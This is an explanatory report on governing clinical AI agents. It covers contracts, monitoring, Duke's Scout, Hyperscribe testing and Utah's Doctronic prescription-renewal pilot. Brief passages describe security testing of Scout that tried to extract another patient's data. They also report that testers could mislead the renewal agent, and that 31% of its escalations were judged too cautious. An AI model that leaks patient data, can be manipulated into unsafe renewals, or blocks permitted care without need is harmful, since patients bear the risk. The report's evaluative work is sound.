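The council also recommends phoning the vendor's existing customers. They can say how long the vendor took to fix a serious fault, which no benchmark measures. Joint Commission and CHAI would ask whether the vendor is willing to validate its tool on a sample that represents the buyer's setting. The network should buy something else if a vendor refuses to let it test the tool on its 900 old results before signing.

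### What the contract should settle

A normal software contract lets the vendor update its product whenever it likes. An update to an agent can replace the part that reads the record and writes the drafts. The council's guide suggests 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches. It also suggests giving the customer a test environment, the right to delay or reject an update, and help returning to the previous version.

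Thirty days is enough time to rerun old cases, but in live silent mode the network would see only about 21 dangerous results. The network may also be unable to keep the old version by rejecting an update if the vendor rents its model from another company and that company withdraws it. The contract should therefore state how long the current version will remain available, and let the network leave without penalty if the new one fails its tests.

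Other terms in the guide protect data and the flow of information:

- The vendor may not train models on the clinic's data without written consent.
- It must report security incidents quickly, for example within 24 to 48 hours.
- It must give at least 12 to 18 months' notice before ending the product.
- Nothing in the contract may limit reports of safety events to regulators.

The hardest term to agree on is who pays for harm. The council warns that vendors may shift risk to healthcare organisations through one-sided contracts. A fairer rule is that whoever could have prevented the harm should bear most of the cost:

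| Cause of harm (invented example) | Who should bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model without notice, and the new one leaves out repeat tests | Vendor |
| A clinic's link to pharmacy records fails, and nobody repairs it for a month | Network |
| The network cuts review time to 20 seconds a draft, and a doctor misses a wrong dose | Network |
| A doctor with enough time approves a dose change without opening the record | Doctor, and the network as her employer |

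A contract between the vendor and the network can settle how the two share the cost of a patient's claim, but not whom the patient may sue. The vendor's promise to cover its share is worthless if the vendor can't afford to pay, so the council's checks on a vendor's finances and insurance matter as much as the contract's wording.

The doctor usually isn't a party to the contract, so the network's own policy has to set out her duties. Many organisations seem to have left them out. *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, in which only 22% of the people who knew of their organisation's AI policies said that these set out the separate responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. The potassium network's policy should state how long a review should take, what the doctor must check, and that she may stop reviewing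 and call the clinical owner if the queue is too long.

Monitoring also takes time, and the vendor and the network may each assume that the other is doing it. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise deciding who will do it before purchase. The vendor can count failed connections and slow drafts across all its customers, but only the network can find out that a patient's repeat test came too late.

### Training and incident reports

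AHRQ wants training to cover when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. The council's guide adds a skills check before staff get access, and refresher training every year or after a major update. In the potassium example, each doctor could review ten practice drafts, four of them faulty, and see at once what she missed. This would be more useful than a lecture, but the network shouldn't expect too much from it, because the doctors in Pakistan who followed wrong advice had completed 20 hours of training.

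Existing incident systems can easily miss an agent's part in an error. Joyce and colleagues explain that patients and families often notice harm first, but most can't see that AI was involved. A nurse may likewise report that a patient's repeat test was a week late without knowing that the agent chose the date. Duke Health, Duke University's health system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report form. When someone ticks it, the usual investigators are joined by the tool's two owners, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team.

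The flag still depends on someone suspecting the AI. The potassium network's software could add it automatically to any incident report about a patient whose results the agent handled in the previous 30 days. At 50 patients a week, this rule would cover about 200 people at a time, and most of their incidents would have nothing to do with the agent. The safety officer could dismiss each of those in a minute.

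Staff should report near misses too, because there are more of them to learn from. If a doctor notices another patient's kidney function in a draft, nobody has come to harm, but the same fault may be in the next draft. The Joint Commission and CHAI also encourage hospitals to share such events, without names, through an independent body. Combining reports from ten networks could reveal a pattern in a rare fault that a single network might see once and dismiss.

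### Scout at Duke

Duke has published one of the most detailed accounts of running a clinical AI system at scale. Its Scout system searches one patient's record in several steps to answer a clinician's question, and links each claim to its source. It doesn't diagnose, recommend treatment or place orders. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* reports that 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and August 2026.

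Duke required clinicians to complete a training course of about 11 minutes before they could use Scout. From 9 July 2026, 8,306 clinicians' accounts were eligible. Within four weeks, 2,671 people had completed the course, and 78% of them had used Scout. Nobody tested whether the course made them better at spotting Scout's errors, and 11 minutes is very little time to learn how.

Scout underwent a three-month security review before its wider launch. Testers tried and failed to extract one patient's data while working in another's record. They found that an early version relied on the record system to determine which patients a user could see, instead of running its own check. They also found that Duke needed a way to verify Scout's activity logs independently. Duke fixed both problems before the launch.

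Scout logs every task with its answer, sources, cost, response time and any feedback. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary found a fault that the logs alone would probably not have revealed: Scout sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke told Scout to copy medicine information word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that task and later for all users.

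In May, Duke's team found that part of the search could, in rare cases, break down midway and leave Scout to answer without evidence. The software had checked for evidence too early, so the team moved the check to just before the answer and added two automatic tests that run before every release. Each time the potassium network fixes a fault, it should likewise add a test case that would reveal the fault if it came back.

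Scout's users can save an instruction and share it with colleagues, and Duke asks for more evidence as more people use it:

| Users of a saved task | Evidence that Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks each answer |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least 5 patients |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, teaching material and a central review |
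| Everyone eligible | Continuous automated checks, with major findings reported to the governance body |

This is a sensible way to avoid a committee meeting for every new instruction, but the lower steps are weak tests. If each case simply passes or fails, a task that gets all five right could still fail up to 45% of the time, and one that gets 30 right could still fail nearly 10% of the time. By August 2026, only two of the 752 tasks that users had saved and run had full approval. Instructions that weren't saved tasks made up 81% of Scout's work. In practice, Scout's safety depended mostly on each user checking the answer.

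Duke also tracked costs and changed what Scout read to reduce them. Searching a patient's whole history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Duke replaced the whole-history option with a two-year window, although users can still enter earlier dates by hand. An agent that searches by itself could miss something important under the same limit. The potassium agent, for example, might miss an old letter about a kidney transplant. Any change made to save money should go through the same tests as a new model.

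Duke knows much more about how people used Scout than about what happened to their patients. The study had no complete record of incidents and didn't establish how Scout affected safety or quality. An earlier randomised trial found that Scout cut task time by 38% without reducing accuracy. Reviewers in that trial checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none that were made up, but by the rule of three, the true rate of made-up claims could still be as high as 1.6%. The potassium network should start recording incidents on the first day, because it can't reconstruct the record later.

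### Hyperscribe and the price of retesting

Hyperscribe is closer to an agent that acts. It listens to a consultation and prepares structured entries for the record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) is its makers' account of how they test each new version before release. Canvas Medical, which sells Hyperscribe, funded the work and employed or contracted four of the researchers.

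The test has 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations with 168 patients. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring rubrics, two for each case. Each rubric is a weighted list of what a good record of the consultation should contain, and a language model scores Hyperscribe's notes against it. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the note the clinician had judged best consistently scored higher on it than the one she had judged worst.

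They tested seven versions. The first four had median scores between 83% and 84%, even though the vendor's team had spent three rounds rewriting instructions, adding safeguards and changing the data format. Switching to newer language models from OpenAI and Anthropic then raised the median by 11 points, to 94.7% in the fifth version, and the last two stayed close to that.

Every change of model calls for a full retest, even when the new model scores higher overall, with separate results for the errors that matter most. If one change of model can move the score so much, the next could make a particular kind of error more common even while the median rises. A quarter of the scores were still about 80% or lower after the jump. Several reviewers also found treatment plans hard to capture in a rubric, so the test may be weakest where a mistake could do the most harm.

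Shah and colleagues also collected 107 comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe with real patients between September and December 2025. The comments led to fixes that the rubrics might not have prompted. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team rewrote the instructions to separate the speakers and changed the transcription service, and such complaints became rare.

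Over the three months, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process works. The trend is weak evidence, and less convincing than the repairs, because they don't relate the comments to the number of consultations. The percentages would change in the same way if annoyed clinicians stopped commenting.

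The clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, including training, or about half a year of full-time work. After that, testing a version cost about $3,600 in computing. The potassium network's test would take less clinician time, 150 hours in total if two clinicians each spend five minutes labelling each of its 900 old results. The network can then reuse the labels for every update, as long as the vendor never sees the sealed cases and clinicians add new cases each year.

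After an update, the technical owner also has to check the settings. The council's guide warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults. If the limit of 20 bookings a day disappeared, the agent might pass every clinical test and still be able to book hundreds.

### An alarm for the potassium agent

Between updates, the network needs a signal that something has changed. Joyce and colleagues suggest thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an early warning, but few people press them. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a system inside an academic medical centre's health record, where users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Junior doctors used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more. At 1.6%, the potassium agent's 50 weekly drafts would receive less than one rating a week.

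Overrides are a better signal because a doctor has to decide on every draft anyway. The network first has to define what counts as an override. Changing an order, a date, a dose or a medical fact counts, but replacing "Dear Mrs" with a first name doesn't. Corrections of planted errors shouldn't count either, because the network put those errors there as a test.

Suppose doctors normally override 10% of the drafts, or five a week. Three of those might be faulty drafts that they caught and two a matter of judgment. The number will vary by luck, and the standard deviation measures how much. For a rate *p* and *n* drafts, a common upper limit is three standard deviations above normal:

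upper limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With an override rate of *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 50 drafts a week, the standard deviation is 4.24 percentage points. The limit is three standard deviations above that rate, or 10 + 12.7 = 22.7%. That is 11.4 drafts, so 12 overrides in a week trigger an inquiry. If only 30 drafts arrive in a holiday week, the limit rises to 26.4%, and eight overrides trigger an inquiry.

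If nothing has changed, 12 or more overrides will occur by chance about once in six years. The network can therefore afford to take every alarm seriously. But the alarm is slow to detect moderate changes:

| True override rate | Chance of an alarm in any week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 0.3% | About 6 years |
| 15% | 6% | About 16 weeks |
| 20% | 29% | 3 to 4 weeks |

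A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. At eight overrides, the network would hold a needless inquiry about every two months, and people would soon stop taking part.

An alarm doesn't show what went wrong, so the clinical owner should read all 12 of that week's overrides and look for something in common. They may all come from one clinic whose medicine lists stopped loading, or from a new doctor who prefers to halve doses rather than stop drugs. The network should also review every override of a dangerous result individually. Only five drafts a week involve dangerous results, so a serious fault could affect all of them without reaching the limit.

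The network should also count the results that reach the agent. It expects about 50 a week, and chance alone should rarely take the number below 29 or above 71. A sudden fall could mean that abnormal results are getting lost before they reach the agent. Overrides could not reveal this, because the agent writes no draft for a result it never receives.

### Why fewer overrides can be bad news

If overrides fall from five a week to one, the agent may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts. The formula gives no useful lower limit for a single week, because three standard deviations below the 10% override rate is less than zero. Over four weeks, with 200 drafts, the lower limit is 3.6%, so seven or fewer overrides should prompt an inquiry.

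The planted errors help separate the two explanations. If doctors still catch about three-quarters of them, the agent has probably improved. If they catch far fewer, the doctors need more time or fewer drafts. With two planted errors a week, though, it could take months to be sure. In the meantime, the network can use the pharmacist's blind check, and the software can report how many drafts the doctors approved within ten seconds.

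Even a steady override rate can hide a problem. Suppose the agent gets worse and produces eight faulty drafts a week instead of four, while tired doctors catch 37.5% of them instead of 75%. They still catch three a week, so the override rate doesn't change, but the number they miss rises from one a week to five. The network therefore can't rely on overrides alone, however carefully it sets the limit.

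### Suspending or retiring the agent

The network should agree in advance on what leads to suspension, because during an incident there will always be a reason to wait another day. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow for the time when a tool is offline. The council's guide describes a gradual response, from slowing the system down, through removing some of its functions, to shutting it down completely. The potassium network's rules might be:

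| Event (invented example) | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more overrides in a week | The agent continues while someone reads the overrides, within two working days | Clinical owner |
| Two wrong bookings in a month that staff found too late | A nurse approves every booking again | Clinical owner |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or suspend the agent if that isn't possible | Technical owner |
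| Another patient's data appears in a draft | Suspend the whole agent at once | Safety officer |
| Nobody can explain an alarm within two weeks | Suspend the function concerned | AI committee |

Finding another patient's data in a draft justifies suspending the agent immediately, because the cause may affect every draft. The cause can also be hard to find. Shah and colleagues list unexplained contamination between patients' data as an example of a problem that needs longer research. The agent shouldn't keep working on real patients during that research.

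An organisation should retire some agents even though they have never caused an incident. The committee could ask once a year whether it would buy each agent again. It may decide that it wouldn't if reviews and escalations now take more time than the agent saves, or if a new protocol lets ordinary software do most of the work. The organisation should also retire an agent that has no clinical owner if nobody takes on the role within a month.

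When the network retires an agent, the technical owner has to close its accounts, revoke its digital keys, make sure that every unfinished case has reached a person, and send new results back to the doctors' inboxes. The vendor should return the network's data within an agreed period (the council's guide suggests 30 days) and certify that it has destroyed its own copies. The network needs the logs before the vendor destroys them. If a patient asks two years later why nobody stopped her spironolactone, the logs may be the only record of what the agent proposed and what the doctor changed.

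## Prescription renewal without prior review in Utah

In the potassium example, a clinician approves every change of medicine before it takes effect. Utah has signed an agreement designed to end this approval for one task, renewing existing prescriptions. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch in January 2026 that Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, charges patients $4 per renewal. The company wants its agent eventually to send renewals to the pharmacy by itself.

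State law normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules so that a company can test a product, and it signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the signed text and includes the company's safety plan and list of medicines.

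### From request to pharmacy

Under the agreement, a renewal goes through six steps:

1. The patient acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain.
2. An outside service verifies her identity.
3. She uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity.
4. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, in case a doctor has since changed the dose.
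5. The agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug calls for.
6. The agent applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If renewal is appropriate, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply to her pharmacy. If not, a doctor takes the case.

The agent may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate when it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, or signs that the medicine is causing complications. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

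These rules are looser than those for the potassium network. The agent must also escalate when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't specify them. If the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets an email address for technical support, but someone with two days of blood thinner left needs a person to take over.

### Which medicines the agent can renew

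The original list has 192 entries in nine classes, from vitamin C and hay fever tablets to blood thinners and drugs for heart failure. It includes both ramipril and spironolactone, which the woman with the potassium of 6.3 takes.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, says the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last claim is overstated, because the list includes spironolactone, and doctors usually check potassium and kidney function in patients who take it. The physician Azra Bihorac, in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), points out that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, also need blood tests to be used safely.

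### Counting the first 250

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts differ on the first number. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, gives it as 250 renewals in each drug class, and Bihorac gives a similar version. The agreement as signed sets it at 250 patients in total and does not tie the number to a drug class, though the office's director can amend the plan in writing.

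If the agent had to complete 250 renewals in each of the nine classes, doctors would review 2,250 renewals in advance. Counting 250 patients in total gives an average of 1.3 patients per medicine, so doctors might never see the agent renew some of the rarer ones. Even if the agent made no serious errors with those 250 patients, its true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

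The third phase would be slow to reveal rare faults. If the agent renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made the same dangerous mistake in five of them, a 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 5% sample would have a 23% chance.

The agreement also lists what to measure before each change of phase, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but it sets no thresholds. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, does set thresholds for its agent, which renews psychiatric medicines other than antipsychotics and controlled substances. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the agent on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

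### Results to September 2026

In May, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

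Doctronic quotes 97% agreement instead. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference: when the first doctor questioned a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. For every 1,000 cases, the percentages work out roughly like this:

| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
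| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 87 |

The 91% is the fairer figure, because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. If they had also reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, and questioned 5% of those, both doctors would have approved 86% of the agent's renewals.

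The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data that Doctronic had given the state, and the radio station KUER published the figures in October. Bihorac reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and that the agent completed fewer than 600, about a quarter, compared with 72% in the May data. The two percentages probably measure different things. Many requests may have ended before the agent reached a decision, for instance because the drug wasn't on the list. If so, the service helps a smaller share of the people who try it than the May figure suggests.

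Both doctors disagreed with the agent on 13 of the reviewed renewals, which were flagged for safety concerns. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals the agent completed, the disagreement rate is above 2%. At that rate, two doctors would question more than 2,000 prescriptions a year if the agent handled 100,000 renewals annually.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. According to the state's page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months in, and Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the agent, though fixed blocks prevent it from dispensing controlled substances.

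But these results come from a pilot with prior review, so the absence of reported harm is evidence about the agent and its reviewers together. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In the latest published update, from Fierce Healthcare in August, the pilot was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal. Utah has given the agent a way to renew prescriptions without prior review, but has not yet shown what happens when it does so.

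The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, and its terms allow one extension of up to a year. Bihorac described the service as still running in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

### What agreement with doctors can show

A high agreement rate shows that a doctor who reads what the agent collected would usually make the same decision as the agent. The rate is useful because an agent that misread doses or ignored side effects would soon score badly. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, officials also told the medical board that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other.

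The agreement rate can't reveal a danger that neither the agent nor the reviewing doctor can see. Suppose the woman with the potassium of 6.3 asks for more spironolactone before anyone has phoned her about the result. She feels well, her bottle matches the prescription record, and she honestly believes and reports that her last blood test was fine. The agent recommends renewal and the doctor agrees, which raises the agreement rate.

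Jaiswal and colleagues made this objection in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. Bihorac reports that they found nothing in the public materials to show that the agent can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that they wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. If they saw the agent's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate further. A stronger test would give independent doctors the patient's full record and hide the agent's decision. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. They can correct mistakes in the data, but they will miss the same dangers as the first reviewers if they see only what the agent collected.

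Disagreement doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, either. When two doctors disagreed, the second usually thought the first had asked for unnecessary information. If doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, a doctor would fail Legion's 98% test, unless the state counts a case as agreement when either of two reviewers approves. Before setting a pass mark, the state should measure how often two doctors agree on the same cases and define agreement the same way for every company.

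The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants independent studies of whether the agent misses significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

Finding out whether patients come to harm requires following them after the renewal. The pilot has completed fewer than 600 renewals, which is too few to reveal rare but serious harm.

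### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The signatories wrote that each renewal is a chance to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that a patient who skips this may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

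Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that the company was following the agreed process, in which a doctor reviews every prescription in the first phase, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that doctors were still approving every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the board's role is advisory, and that the office can change or cancel the pilot if it isn't safe enough. The state invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

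The reply is a good argument against suspending phase one, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should reach phase three. The board was right to object to being left out. Perrone reported in July that none of the five specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the board, as well as an advisory group that includes doctors and pharmacists. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who has criticised the pilot, is on the advisory group.

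### Renewing without the full record

The office's May memorandum takes up the missing records. Surescripts data can show that a patient collected her spironolactone, but not her kidney function, or a hospital's note that she should stop taking it. The office considered three options:

| Option | Requirement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | Doctronic must retrieve the patient's record, or she must accept a free video visit | Patients who can't or won't do either get no renewal |
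| B | Doctronic recommends retrieving the record or a video visit, and notes the reason if she declines | She can still get a renewal without either |
| C | No change | The information gap remains |

The office recommended B. It argued that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own record. Requiring full records from Doctronic, the office argued, would hold it to a higher standard than its competitors.

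This comparison is only partly fair, because an emergency refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and a pharmacist may know the patient. The office concedes that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It also worries that option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The number excluded would probably be much smaller, because most of these people could still take the video visit.

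A video visit wouldn't reveal a potassium of 6.3 unless somebody ordered a blood test. For that reason, the memorandum's separate rules for particular drugs may protect patients more than any of the three options:

- Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, comes off the list.
- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the agent must ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" sends the case to a doctor.
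- Patients on those three drugs first get 30 days' supply, then need a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.
- The agent may not renew short, tapering courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone need a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a water tablet, need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

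These rules are specific enough for ordinary software to enforce. The memorandum has no such rules for spironolactone. The state's later slides list the removal of one drug, stricter requirements on records and a clearer process for certain drugs, so the office seems to have carried out at least part of the plan.

### Patients who run out of medicine

Supporters of the pilot argue that the old system also harms people. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five Utah counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and the office reports waits of weeks or months for new patients. A patient who runs out of apixaban on a Saturday risks a stroke that a renewal within minutes could prevent. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

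Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including for patients who can't afford the drug. Other patients forget their tablets or stop because of side effects. Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* reports that Gerke and colleagues, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine, ask whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem.

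A fast renewal can also cause a patient to miss a useful visit. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for other checks. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, says he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

Nobody has published how many of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone without their medicine, or how many would have seen their doctor anyway. The state had no robust evidence of benefit in the spring because it had left most of the measurements of it to later phases. It could start by comparing how many days patients go without medicine before and after they join.

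### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement waives licensing rules but not patients' right to sue. The state won't treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice, and it won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This protects her from blame for a decision she didn't make. But once prior review ends, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the case.

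Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring the agent, but its public terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renews one drug every month pays $24 over six months, so her cap would be $200. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for renewals in the pilot, lifting the relationship disclaimer and the damages cap. The later slides list updated terms among the changes.

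Jaiswal and colleagues reported that the terms also required individual arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. The company does have malpractice insurance. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled who is liable for such errors, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

A harmed patient may also struggle to prove what happened. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision but exempts the agent from the usual telehealth duty to keep her medical record and make it available to her. Before phase two, the state should give patients a right to the log of their own renewal.

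### More companies and first prescriptions

Utah extended its programme in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the new pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that outside evaluators will take part.

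The acne pilot goes beyond renewals because the AI can issue a patient's first prescription. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that a doctor must still review every case. Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approval of one modest use soon leads to approval of much larger ones. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, before it had published any results from renewals without prior review. Requiring a doctor's approval limits the immediate risk, but the state has about 40 more proposals to assess.

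The state now asks for some of what Doctronic's agreement lacks. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, applicants must propose benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a procedure for going back if results get worse. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also expects a public quarterly report with the current phase and the dates of any changes.

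The health systems could supply the missing evidence by giving the evaluators access to their records. For patients who agree, an evaluator could check each renewal against laboratory results and notes that the agent did not have, and count how many renewals a doctor with the full record would have stopped.
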